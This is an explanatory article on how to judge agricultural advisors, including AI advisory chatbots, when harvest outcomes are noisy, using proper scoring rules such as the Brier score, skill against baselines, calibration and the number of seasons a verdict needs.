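# Judging an advisor's competence when feedback is slow, sparse and confounded

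## Why a harvest says little about the advice behind it

An agricultural advisor tells a farmer what to sow, when to sow it or how much fertiliser to spread. The advisor may be a government extension agent (a public employee who brings research to farms), an agronomist employed by a seed merchant, a neighbour or, increasingly, an AI system reached by phone. Judging the advisor's competence means working out whether farmers who follow the advice do better than the same farmers would have done without it. A single harvest provides very little information about this. Most methods for judging an advisor come from weather forecasting, where services have long scored their own forecasts, and plant breeding, where new varieties are tested over many sites and years.

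Suppose a wheat grower in eastern England usually applies 220 kg of nitrogen per hectare, and an advisor recommends 30 kg less. The grower agrees, and the advice looks successful when the field yields 8.2 tonnes per hectare (t/ha) in August, a tonne more than the year before. The official statistics in *Cereal and oilseed production in the United Kingdom 2025* (2026) put the national average for wheat at 7.2 t/ha.

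Nitrogen feeds the crop, so cutting it will usually leave the yield flat or slightly lower, and the extra tonne came from something other than the cut. The reason to cut nitrogen is to save money. AHDB's *Using farm experience to improve N management for wheat (LearN)*, the summary of a project in which 18 British farmers tested their own nitrogen rates, uses prices of £0.70 a kilogram for fertiliser nitrogen and £140 a tonne for grain. At those prices, applying 30 kg/ha less nitrogen saves £21 per hectare, enough to pay for a yield loss of 0.15 t/ha. Whether the advice was good depends on whether the cut reduced the yield by less than that.

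The real effect of such a cut is probably close to that break-even point. According to *Theory to field*, an article in the British crop magazine CPM, the last 30–35 kg of nitrogen typically adds very little wheat, and the modelled response to the final application averaged 0.1 t/ha, varying by season. The effect looks similar in American maize. In *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty*, Palmero, Davidson and colleagues (2026) estimated that cutting nitrogen by 12–16% would reduce expected yield by 0.06 to 0.16 t/ha, on sites that yielded 8.5 to 16.5 t/ha.

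*Big data, small explanatory and predictive power* (Silva, van Heerwaarden and colleagues, 2023) analysed farm records in which Dutch wheat averaged 8.7 t/ha in 2015, 7.2 in 2016 and 8.3 in 2017. The fall from 2015 to 2016 is ten times the 0.15 t/ha on which the verdict depends. Midway through the 2026 British harvest, a survey reported in *Report shows wheat yields below average on 90% of farms* (Farmers Weekly, 2026) put wheat yields at 6.8 t/ha, 13% below the five-year average. Even a grower who had taken excellent advice that spring would probably have had a disappointing harvest.

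### Slow, sparse and confounded

Feedback is slow when the result comes long after the decision. A grower who sows winter wheat in October harvests it the following July or August. By then the grower may have ordered next year's seed, and the company behind an AI advisor may have replaced the model that gave the advice.

Feedback is sparse because a wheat field gives only one harvest a year. A grower who keeps the same advisor for a decade has ten results to learn from. Adding fields provides less new evidence than their number suggests, because the same weather affects all of them. When nine in ten farms fall below average in the same summer, as in the 2026 survey, their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to hundreds of independent ones.

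Feedback is confounded when other influences affect the same result and the result alone cannot separate them. For harvests, the main one is weather. *Increased probability of hot and dry weather extremes during the growing season* attributes about 25% of the year-to-year variation in global wheat yields to weather, and 38–62% for maize. *Climate variation explains a third of global crop yield variability* puts the share at 32–39% across maize, rice, wheat and soybean, counting only areas where the link was statistically detectable, and at over 60% in some places. The estimates differ because the crops, regions and models differ, and none is for a single field, where local hail and slugs also affect the yield.

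Differences in soil can also hide the effect of a change in nitrogen. Growers can remove most of the weather's influence by comparing two nitrogen rates side by side in one field. The LearN farmers did this, giving alternate tramlines (the strips between tractor wheelings) 60 kg more or 60 kg less than their standard rate. AHDB reports that the natural variation in yield across the field was still usually much greater than the effect of the nitrogen. Only about half of the 142 comparisons supported a firm conclusion, even though the change in nitrogen was twice the one made by the grower in the example.

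Prices can change whether advice looks good or bad, even if the yield is the same. If the 30 kg cut reduces yield by 0.12 t/ha, the grower gains money overall when grain is £140 a tonne but loses money when it is £200.

A harvest also depends on the farmer's own choices. Palmero and colleagues note that American maize growers typically apply more nitrogen than recommended, as insurance against running short in a good year, so their harvests reflect advice they only partly followed. Farmers who seek out an advisor may also be more likely to weed on time and buy better seed. In Silva and colleagues' Ethiopian data, the amounts of nitrogen and phosphorus that farmers applied were the most important variables for explaining both wheat and maize yields.

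An analyst with ordinary farm data can't record all these influences and subtract them. Silva and colleagues came about as close as anyone could, fitting a machine-learning model to 10,940 field-years (one field in one year) from three countries, with 87 variables on climate, soil and management. The model explained at most 65% of the variation in cereal yields in the Netherlands and less than 45% in Ethiopia and the Philippines. For most of the crops, it did considerably worse on regions or years outside its training data. In the Netherlands, the most useful variables described weather during the growing season, which nobody knows at sowing. The unexplained variation is still many times larger than the effect of 30 kg of nitrogen.

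Daily weather forecasting has almost none of these problems. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain for tomorrow will know the next day whether it rained. Over a 180-day season, daily forecasts for 100 weather stations produce 18,000 pairs of forecast and result. Neighbouring stations often get rain on the same days, but the pairs still hold plenty of independent information. What the public does with the forecast also doesn't change whether it rains. A forecaster with a systematic fault, such as too much confidence about dry days, can therefore find it within a season and correct it, while the same fault in a crop advisor might go unnoticed for the rest of the advisor's career.

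### Forecasts, recommendations and outcomes

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, a recommendation is a statement about what to do, and an outcome is what happened. People often confuse the three, usually by treating a good outcome as proof that the forecast and the recommendation were sound.

An advisor might tell a farmer to sow a week later because there is an 80% chance that the next ten days will be dry, and seed sown now would sit in dry soil. The farmer waits, and it rains on the third day. The rain doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since about one in five such forecasts should end this way. To judge the forecast, someone has to collect many occasions on which the advisor said 80% and count how often the dry spell came.

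The recommendation needs a different test, because whether waiting was right depends on what sowing at once would have yielded in the same season and on what the farmer stood to lose either way. An advisor can forecast the rain perfectly and still give bad advice, for instance by telling a farmer with a working irrigation pump to wait for it. Advice based on a bad forecast can also turn out well by luck. The test should also take into account what the advisor could have known at the time, since a decision that was sensible given the information available in May was still sensible even if the harvest in September is poor.

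Measuring the outcome is harder than it sounds. The LearN farmers had trouble with fertiliser spreaders whose throws overlapped between strips and with yield data that needed cleaning before use.

Even a careful experiment may leave the right recommendation uncertain. Palmero and colleagues had data from 32 plots at each site, four for each of eight nitrogen rates from 0 to 315 kg/ha. For the 2015 trial at Lewis, Iowa, their best estimate of the rate that maximised yield was 149 kg/ha, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, given the model and the data) from 114 to 191. They made this estimate in hindsight, from that field's own results. Across the sites, the interval for the most profitable rate was 81 kg/ha wide on average. If two advisors differ by 30 kg/ha, even a full field trial may not show which of them is right.

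### The statistical terms

A baseline is the forecast or practice the user would have relied on without the advisor. For example, if the rains have arrived by 15 June in 14 of the past 20 years, a farmer with no advisor can reasonably forecast a 70% chance that they will do so this year. Skill is how much better a forecaster scores than a baseline, so a claim of skill means little unless it names the baseline. If an advisor's forecasts of the first rains are off by six days on average, and the long-run average date is off by eight, the advisor has cut the error by a quarter. But if the village elders are also off by six days, the advisor has no skill relative to them.

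An advisor is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of 50 events that an advisor puts at 70%, about 35 should happen, and if only 25 do, the advisor is overconfident. But an advisor can be well calibrated without being useful. A farmer who says 70% every June, based on the historical record, may be perfectly calibrated and have nothing more to tell us about this June.

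The effect of a recommendation is the difference between the harvest and the counterfactual, meaning what the same season would have produced had the grower not followed the advice. Suppose the advice is to use less nitrogen, and the field yields 7.6 t/ha while a strip left at the old rate yields 7.7. The strip's yield is an estimate of the counterfactual, so the estimated effect of the advice is a loss of 0.1 t/ha. A comparison with last year's yield of 7.2 t/ha would have suggested a gain of 0.4, but last year had different weather. Most growers leave no such strip and have to guess the counterfactual.

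The remaining terms concern luck. In the American trial behind *Modeling Long-Term Corn Yield Response to Nitrogen Rate and Crop Rotation*, maize that followed soybean varied from year to year by about 13% of its mean yield. On a farm that averages 10 t/ha, that is a typical swing of 1.3 t/ha. The standard error is the typical distance between an average over a limited number of years and the true long-run average. It equals the yearly swing divided by the square root of the number of years, so it is 1.3 ÷ √4 = 0.65 t/ha after four years and takes sixteen years to fall to half that.

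Suppose this farm averaged 10.0 t/ha in the four years before it hired an advisor and 10.5 in the four years after. The standard error of the difference is about 0.92 t/ha. If the advisor had no effect, luck alone would still produce a gap of at least 0.5 t/ha, in either direction, nearly 60% of the time. A gap is conventionally called statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, which here would require a gap of about 1.8 t/ha.

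Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If an advisor added half a tonne every year, which would be an excellent result, the before-and-after comparison with four years on each side would have a power of about 8%. It would miss the advisor's contribution roughly eleven times in twelve. A finding of "no significant effect" from such a test therefore does not show that the advice was worthless, and critics can misuse it as easily as salesmen can misuse one good year.

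### AI systems that advise farmers

According to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, most countries have only one extension agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers. Many new AI services aim to fill that gap. *Beyond the model* (Kpodo, 2026) describes them as offering tailored information on anything from pests to commodity prices.

A farmer with a smartphone can ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini about anything from nitrogen to tax. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026), from the technology non-profit Digital Green, describes unmodified language models as prone to unsupported recommendations and generic advice. Digital Green's remedy is to train a model on individual facts that experts have checked, and to have a separate layer turn those facts into replies that suit the farmer. Its chatbot has reached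 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries, by the World Bank's count. Virtual Agronomist, from the organisation iSDA, works over WhatsApp and covers more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries. iSDA promotes it as a way to raise yields and profits.

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five other extension services that follow a similar plan in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Speech recognition and machine translation let farmers ask questions aloud in their own language. A language model then answers using weather, soil and market data and a curated library of farming documents.

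India's government has done the most to back such tools. PIB, the government's press office, says the chatbot Kisan e-Mitra had answered more than 9.3 million queries by December 2025. Kisan e-Mitra deals with government payments, though, and a farmer can check an answer about a missing payment far sooner than an answer about sowing. Bharat-VISTAAR, which the agriculture minister launched in February 2026, covers more agronomy. News On AIR's *Union Agriculture Minister Launches farmers’ digital companion ‘Bharat Vistaar’* (2026) lists crop advice, market prices and weather, all available through a single phone call. The service began in Hindi and English, with more languages to follow, according to NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes the promise as "faster, simpler, and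 more accessible" advice that leads to better productivity and resilience.

Large commercial farms use different products. The Western Producer's *How artificial intelligence is changing on-farm agronomy and decision-making* (2026) describes tools that turn soil tests, weather stations, satellite images and machinery data into recommendations for a particular field. Their makers market them as a faster, more consistent way to do work that agronomists used to do by hand.

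AI weather forecasts also reach farmers by text message. The most prominent, which predicted the monsoon's local arrival, went to 38 million Indian farmers in 2025. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* presents them as help in deciding when to plant, whether to buy more seed or switch crops, and when to wait. The forecasts were probabilistic, as *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains, so anyone who kept the messages could compare them with the rain a few weeks later. A chatbot's recommendation to use 30 kg less nitrogen can't be checked this way unless it comes with an estimate of the resulting yield loss and a level of confidence in that estimate.

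## Turning advice into forecasts and scoring them

Farmers usually get advice in a form that nobody can score. Suppose an advisor tells a farmer in central India in late May, "Delay sowing, the rains look late." If heavy rain falls on 12 June, the advisor can say that the rains only looked late. If it falls on 22 June, the two may disagree about whether that counts as late. To test the advisor's knowledge, someone has to restate the advice before the season as forecasts, meaning probabilities of events that will clearly have happened or not by a stated date.

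### From a recommendation to checkable events

On 1 June the farmer could ask the advisor for three probabilities and write next to each one the estimate a farmer without an advisor would have given.

| Event | Advisor's probability | Baseline | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rains begin after 25 June | 60% | 40% (8 of the past 20 years) | Daily readings from the nearest official rain gauge, by 31 July |
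| A false start: a wet spell before 25 June, then ten dry days in a row within a month | 35% | 25% (5 of the past 20 years) | The same gauge, by 31 July |
| A strip sown on 1 July yields more than a strip sown on 15 June in the same field | 70% | 50% (no record to go on) | Weighed grain from both strips, by 30 November |

Terms like "the rains begin" still need definitions. This one could mean the first day of a five-day spell with at least 30 mm of rain that isn't followed within a month by ten dry days in a row. The third event is closest to the recommendation itself, but scoring it requires a strip sown on each date, which few farmers will have.

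Monsoon forecasters already work in roughly this way. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind the monsoon messages that Indian farmers received in 2025. They define the onset of the rains as the first wet spell that a crop-damaging dry spell doesn't soon follow, and they take historical onset dates from the India Meteorological Department's rain gauges. They also archived the 2025 forecasts publicly as they produced them, so nobody could revise one after the rain came. Under their definition, nobody can confirm an onset on 20 June until about 20 July, because a damaging dry spell could still come in between.

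The forecast should specify the place as carefully as the date. Mason points out in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, a chapter in a handbook on forecast verification, that it is often unclear whether a seasonal forecast applies to the average over an area or to every location in it, and the two readings can lead to different verdicts. A district can have a wet June on average while one of its villages stays dry. The farmer should therefore name a specific rain gauge, and a second one in case the first breaks.

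The log should contain the date, the exact question and answer, and the version of any AI model that gave the answer. A score that mixes versions measures their average performance, as Mason notes of weather models, and may be a poor guide to the version the farmer will use next year. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently the second time, so the farmer needs a rule for which answer to score, such as counting only the first.

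If the advisor declines to give a probability, the log should record that too. Mason distinguishes a refusal from a forecast that repeats the historical frequency. An advisor who gives such a forecast is claiming that this year's odds are the usual ones.

A probability is also more useful to the farmer than a plain yes or no. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a 30% chance that the first rains prove false. A farmer who lives off the crop may find that too risky and wait, while one with a secure income from elsewhere may sow. Neither can weigh the risk if the forecaster says only that the true onset isn't expected in the next two weeks.

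### The Brier score and why honesty pays

The Brier score is the usual measure for yes-or-no events. Write the stated probability p as a number between 0 and 1, and code the outcome y as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

where Σ means adding up over all the forecasts. An advisor who gives a 60% chance of late rains scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if they are late and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if they aren't. Lower is better. An advisor who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

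Brier (1950), in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability*, proposed the score as a remedy for "playing the system", when forecasters say whatever will earn the best mark instead of what they expect. In the paper's example of ten real forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.095 in the modern form of the score, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Brier's own figures are twice as large (0.19 and 0.42) because the original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain".

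The remedy works because the Brier score is proper, meaning that advisors can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose an advisor believes the probability of late rains is q but states p. With probability q the rains are late and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q they aren't, and the score is p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

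The term q(1 − q) depends only on what the advisor believes, so changing p does not affect it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the advisor gets the lowest expected score only by stating q. The Brier score for a whole record is the average of the scores for its individual forecasts, so the same holds for each of them.

The logarithmic score is also proper. The penalty for each forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the advisor gave to what actually happened:

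Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Absolute error, the distance between p and y, isn't proper, though it looks simpler. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For an advisor who believes 70%, this is 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises to 1. The table shows this advisor's expected penalty for four values of p.

| Stated probability (belief: 70%) | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
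|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under absolute error, the advisor does best by claiming to be certain, and so does an advisor who is only 55% sure. A farmer would therefore hear the same confident forecast from both. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find the same fault in the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no event, this score equals 1 minus the absolute error.

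Counting hits has a different weakness. If a forecast counts as right whenever the outcome given the higher probability happens, an advisor gets the same score for saying 51% as for saying 99%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, class this measure as proper but not strictly proper. An honest advisor loses nothing, but neither does one who exaggerates, as long as the stated probability is on the same side of 50% as the advisor's actual estimate.

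### Ten seasons, two advisors and climatology

Suppose that every year for ten years, advisors A and B forecast whether the rains will begin after 25 June. A third advisor, C, gives a 40% chance every year, because the rains were late in 40% of the previous 20 years. C's forecasts match climatology, so the two share a column.

| Season | Rains late? | A says | A's score | B says | B's score | Score for C and climatology (always 40%) |
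|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| 2 | yes | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.36 |
| 3 | no | 60% | 0.36 | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| 4 | no | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| 5 | yes | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.36 |
| 6 | no | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.9025 | 0.16 |
| 7 | yes | 20% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.36 |
| 8 | no | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| 9 | yes | 60% | 0.16 | 5% | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
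| 10 | no | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Total | 4 late | | 2.00 | | 1.825 | 2.40 |
| Brier score (mean) | | | 0.200 | | 0.1825 | 0.240 |
| Skill | | | 17% | | 24% | 0% |

The last row compares each advisor with climatology:

Skill = 1 − (advisor's Brier score ÷ climatology's Brier score)

A perfect record has a skill of 100%. A skill of zero means the advisor did no better than climatology, and a negative skill means the farmer would have been better off using the historical frequency.

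C is calibrated but useless, like the farmer who says 70% every June. The rains were late in four years out of ten, matching C's forecast of 40%, but C's forecasts don't show in which years to wait and in which to sow early.

B has the best Brier score despite being badly wrong in seasons 6 and 9, which account for nearly all of B's total squared error. If B had been badly wrong in season 10 too, saying 95% instead of 5%, B's skill would have been −14%, so ten seasons are too few to rank the two advisors reliably.

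Skill depends heavily on the baseline, and climatology is sometimes too easy to beat. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, recommends a harder baseline when the record contains a trend or when one year tends to resemble the last. The paper's example uses forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear trend. The forecasts reduced the error score by about 36% compared with climatology, but by only 23% compared with a forecast based on the previous summer's temperature.

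A sensible baseline for monsoon onset also changes as dry weeks go by. Aitken and colleagues' one-week forecasts improved on a fixed climatology by about 25%, but improved on one that was updated during the season by only about 15%.

The evaluator should fix the baseline before the season and score it on the same events as the advisor. The climatological frequency should come from earlier years, because nobody could have known the frequency for the ten test seasons in advance. In Brier's example, a constant forecast of the true frequency, 30%, scored 0.42 on the original scale, while a constant forecast of 20%, based on an imperfect historical record, would have scored 0.44. A forecaster who anticipates that the whole period will be wetter than usual deserves credit for that difference.

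Calculating skill separately for each year and averaging the results is also a mistake. Suppose climatology gives a 40% chance of late rains and an advisor believes the chance is 60%. If the advisor forecasts 60%, the skill for that year will be 56% if the rains are late and −125% if they aren't, so the advisor should expect an average of −17%. Repeating climatology's 40% would guarantee a skill of zero. The yearly average would therefore encourage the advisor to withhold useful information.

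Dividing the ten-year totals, as in the table, largely avoids this. Gneiting and Raftery warn that a skill score is still generally not proper, although the gain from reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### Calibration, resolution and the difficulty of the task

A Brier score alone can't show why an advisor did well or badly. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and forecasters still use the result:

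Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, group the forecasts by stated probability. In group k, let pₖ be the stated probability, nₖ the number of forecasts, and fₖ the share of them after which the event happened. Let b be the frequency of the event over the whole record. Then

Reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (pₖ − fₖ)²

Resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − b)²

Uncertainty = b(1 − b)

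The algebra is the same as in the proof that the Brier score is proper. Within group k, the average score is (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). Averaging the first term over the groups gives reliability. Averaging the second gives b(1 − b) minus resolution, because the average of fₖ² exceeds b² by the variance of the fₖ, which is the resolution.

| | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
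|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.024 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.1825 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Despite its name, the reliability term measures calibration error, so a higher value is worse. B said 95% in four seasons, and the rains were late in three of them, or 75%. B said 5% in the other six, and the rains were late in one, or 17%. Both figures suggest overconfidence. A said 60% in five seasons, and the rains were late in three of them. A said 20% in the other five, and the rains were late in one. Both forecasts match the observed frequencies, so A's reliability term is zero.

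Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate late years from the rest. The frequency of late rains differed by 58 percentage points between B's two groups and by 40 points between A's. B therefore knew more about the coming season than A, but was overconfident. C put every year in the same group, so C's forecasts have no resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, and is highest, at 0.25, when it happens half the time. In a district where the rains are late once in 20 years, an advisor could forecast a 5% chance of late rains every year and score about 0.05, far better than A or B, without knowing anything about the coming season. Gneiting and Raftery therefore advise great care in comparing scores from different places or seasons.

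A farmer can correct for poor calibration. If B's 95% has meant about 75% in practice, the farmer can read it as 75%. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always repair reliability but can't improve resolution. Siegert shows that the reliability term exactly equals the improvement such a correction would have made. Replacing each of B's forecasts with the frequency observed in its group would lower B's Brier score to 0.158 and raise B's skill to 34%. The 34% overstates B's skill, though, because the correction is based on the same ten seasons used to score it.

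An evaluator who looks only at the skill score may reject useful advice. Mason gives an idealised example with ten forecasts of above-median rainfall, five at 80% and five at 20%. Above-median rain followed three of the 80% forecasts and two of the 20% forecasts. The Brier score is 0.28, against 0.25 for climatology, so the skill is −12%. Yet above-median rain was more common after the 80% forecasts than after the 20% forecasts. If the forecaster had said 60% and 40% instead, the skill would have been 4%. Mason argues that rejecting the forecasts outright would be wrong. That seems right for a farmer who can correct the probabilities, but the negative score is a fair warning to one who takes the 80% at face value.

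### Choosing a score

B beats A on the Brier score but loses on the logarithmic score, where penalties over the ten seasons add up to 5.87 for A, 6.40 for B and 6.73 for climatology. The whole difference comes from B's two confident misses, which add 3.00 each to B's total. The next table shows how the two scores diverge as an advisor becomes more confident about something that doesn't happen.

| Probability given to an event that didn't happen | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
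|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1.00 | infinite |

The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so a wrong forecast made at 99.9% scores only slightly worse than one made at 95%. Under the logarithmic score, a wrong forecast made with certainty gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. An evaluator who uses the logarithmic score with only a few seasons should probably ask for probabilities between 1% and 99%, so that one careless answer doesn't outweigh all the others.

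More data wouldn't necessarily make the two scores agree. Every proper score ranks a perfect forecaster first in the long run, but different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, note that people nearly always pick one of a few familiar scores and that there is little research on how to choose. One approach they mention is to base the score on what the person acting on the forecast stands to gain or lose.

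Those costs and benefits also help us choose between the familiar scores. Suppose drought-tolerant seed costs an extra 1,000 rupees and saves 5,000 if the rains fail. Buying it pays on average when the chance of the rains failing is above 20%. For another farmer, with different land and savings, the threshold might be 5% or 60%.

Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Mark Schervish that if farmers' thresholds for acting are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the stakes are otherwise equal, the average loss from decisions that turn out wrong is proportional to the Brier score. The logarithmic score gives extra weight to farmers with thresholds near 0 or 100%. It therefore suits advice about rare disasters, where a farmer might act on a risk of 2% but not 0.1%. For ordinary questions about late rains, the Brier score seems the better default.

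Neither score helps much with the most extreme events. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that a forecast of a quantity such as rainfall can come arbitrarily close to the best possible expected score and still be wrong about the extremes. A good record on ordinary seasons is therefore weak evidence about an advisor's judgement of a once-in-a-century drought.

Some outcomes come in order, such as the week in which the rains begin. The ranked probability score is designed for these. Number the weeks from 1 to K, let Pₖ be the total probability that the advisor gave to week k or earlier, and let Oₖ be 1 if the rains had begun by the end of week k and 0 if they hadn't. For one season,

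Ranked probability score = Σ (Pₖ − Oₖ)², adding up from k = 1 to K − 1

Each term is the Brier penalty for a yes-or-no forecast that the rains will have begun by that week. Some authors divide the sum by K − 1.

Suppose two advisors forecast which of four weeks the rains will begin in. One gives the weeks probabilities of 10%, 20%, 60% and 10%, and the other gives them 10%, 20%, 10% and 60%. If the rains begin in week 2, both advisors get a logarithmic score of 1.61, because both gave that week 20%. The ranked probability score is worse for the second advisor (0.86) than for the first (0.51), because the second's favoured week was further from the actual one. A farmer who had seed and labour ready for week 3 could probably adjust, while one who had planned for week 4 might lose more of the season, so the ranked probability score is the natural choice for sowing weeks. Mason describes it as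 the most common skill measure for probabilistic seasonal forecasts.

The choice of scoring rule can change how impressive a forecasting system looks. Aitken and colleagues report that, for 2000–2024, their forecasts improved on a fixed climatology by 5–10% on the Brier score and by 20–25% on the ranked probability score. A supplier could truthfully quote only the second figure, so a buyer should ask for both.

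The continuous ranked probability score extends the ranked probability score to quantities without natural categories, such as the yield lost to a nitrogen cut. It adds up the Brier penalties over every possible threshold. If an advisor gives a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the result. An evaluator can therefore score "you will lose 0.1 t/ha" and a full range of probabilities in the same units and compare them.

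The evaluator should choose the score before the season and tell the advisor. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions. Only ten had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. Grading an advisor by an undisclosed rule would repeat that mistake. Hullman and colleagues also note that an evaluator can safely apply one proper score to probabilities collected under another, since honest reporting earns the best expected score under both. A log of probabilities therefore stays useful even if a later evaluator prefers a different proper score.

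### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows a forecaster's calibration by plotting the stated probability on the horizontal axis and how often events given that probability happened on the vertical axis. Points for a well-calibrated forecaster lie close to the diagonal. If the points for high probabilities fall below the diagonal and those for low probabilities lie above it, the forecaster is overconfident.

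Brier published an early table of this kind, from 85 forecasts of rain. Rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, and 7% of those below 20%. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. Aitken and colleagues also found overconfidence in the raw probabilities of monsoon onset from NGCM, a Google weather model that combines physics with machine learning, and corrected the probabilities before sending anything to farmers.

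When forecasts can take any value, the evaluator has to sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot one point for each bin. The diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues used 86 daily rain forecasts from each method for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. They plotted one method's forecasts with nine, ten and eleven equal bins and got drastically different diagrams.

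Their solution is to let an algorithm choose the bins, on the condition that the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. For the rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the algorithm put all the forecasts from 17% to 38% in one bin, where it rained 12.5% of the time, and those from 40% to 81% in another, where it rained 48% of the time.

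Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve might stray by chance. The band assumes that the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful when they are for neighbouring days or villages.

If diagrams based on 86 forecasts can be this unstable, ten forecasts are far too few. A's diagram would have two points, each based on five seasons. The point for 60% lies exactly on the diagonal because the rains were late in three of those five seasons. But even if A's 60% were perfectly accurate, the rains would be late in exactly three of five seasons only 35% of the time. They would be late in two or fewer 32% of the time, and in four or five 34% of the time. B's overconfidence is also less certain than it looks. An advisor whose 95% and 5% forecasts were both accurate would still be wrong at least twice in ten seasons about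 9% of the time.

Mason reaches the same conclusion about seasonal forecasts in general, and says that a meaningful diagram usually requires pooling forecasts over a large area. An evaluator could pool an advisor's forecasts for many districts, but the districts share much of their weather. Pooling can also hide that an advisor is overconfident in one region and too cautious in another.

For a single farm with ten seasons, it makes more sense to check whether the advisor gives higher probabilities to the years that turn out late than to check calibration. Mason recommends a discrimination score, which takes every pair of seasons with different outcomes and counts how often the advisor gave the late year the higher probability of being late. Ties count as half. The ten seasons contain 24 such pairs. B scores 79% and A scores 71%. C, who gives the same probability every year, scores 50%, no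 better than tossing a coin.

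## How many years of forecasts a verdict needs

Ten seasons were too few to rank advisors A and B. The number needed depends on how good the advisor is and what the evaluator wants to show. Suppose an advisor is right about late rains in 70% of years, while a coin toss would be right in 50%. The advisor would need about 37 years to show that they know something about the coming season, and about 130 to show that their stated probabilities beat climatology.

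### Deriving the number of years

Suppose the rains are late in half of all years. The climatological forecast is then 50% every year, and its Brier score is always 0.25. The advisor gives late rains a 70% chance when they think late rains are more likely, and 30% when they don't. They are calibrated, so the outcome they favour happens in 70% of years. In those years they score 0.09 and beat climatology by 0.16. In the other 30% they score 0.49 and lose to climatology by 0.24.

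Average gain per year = 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04

Standard deviation = (0.16 + 0.24) × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.183

A gain of 0.04 is a skill of 16%, better than the 5–10% of Aitken and colleagues' monsoon forecasts. But the typical swing from year to year is more than four times the average gain, so it takes many years to distinguish the gain from luck.

After N years, the average gain has a standard error of 0.183/√N. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning a declaration of success for an advisor who is really no better than climatology. Only results in the advisor's favour count as success, so this is a one-sided test, and the observed average has to exceed 1.645 standard errors. The evaluator also wants a power of 80%, which Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*, describe as common practice in medical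 research. For that, the true average gain has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold:

0.04 = (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.183/√N

N = (2.487 × 0.183 ÷ 0.04)² ≈ 130

With only ten seasons, the power is about 15%.

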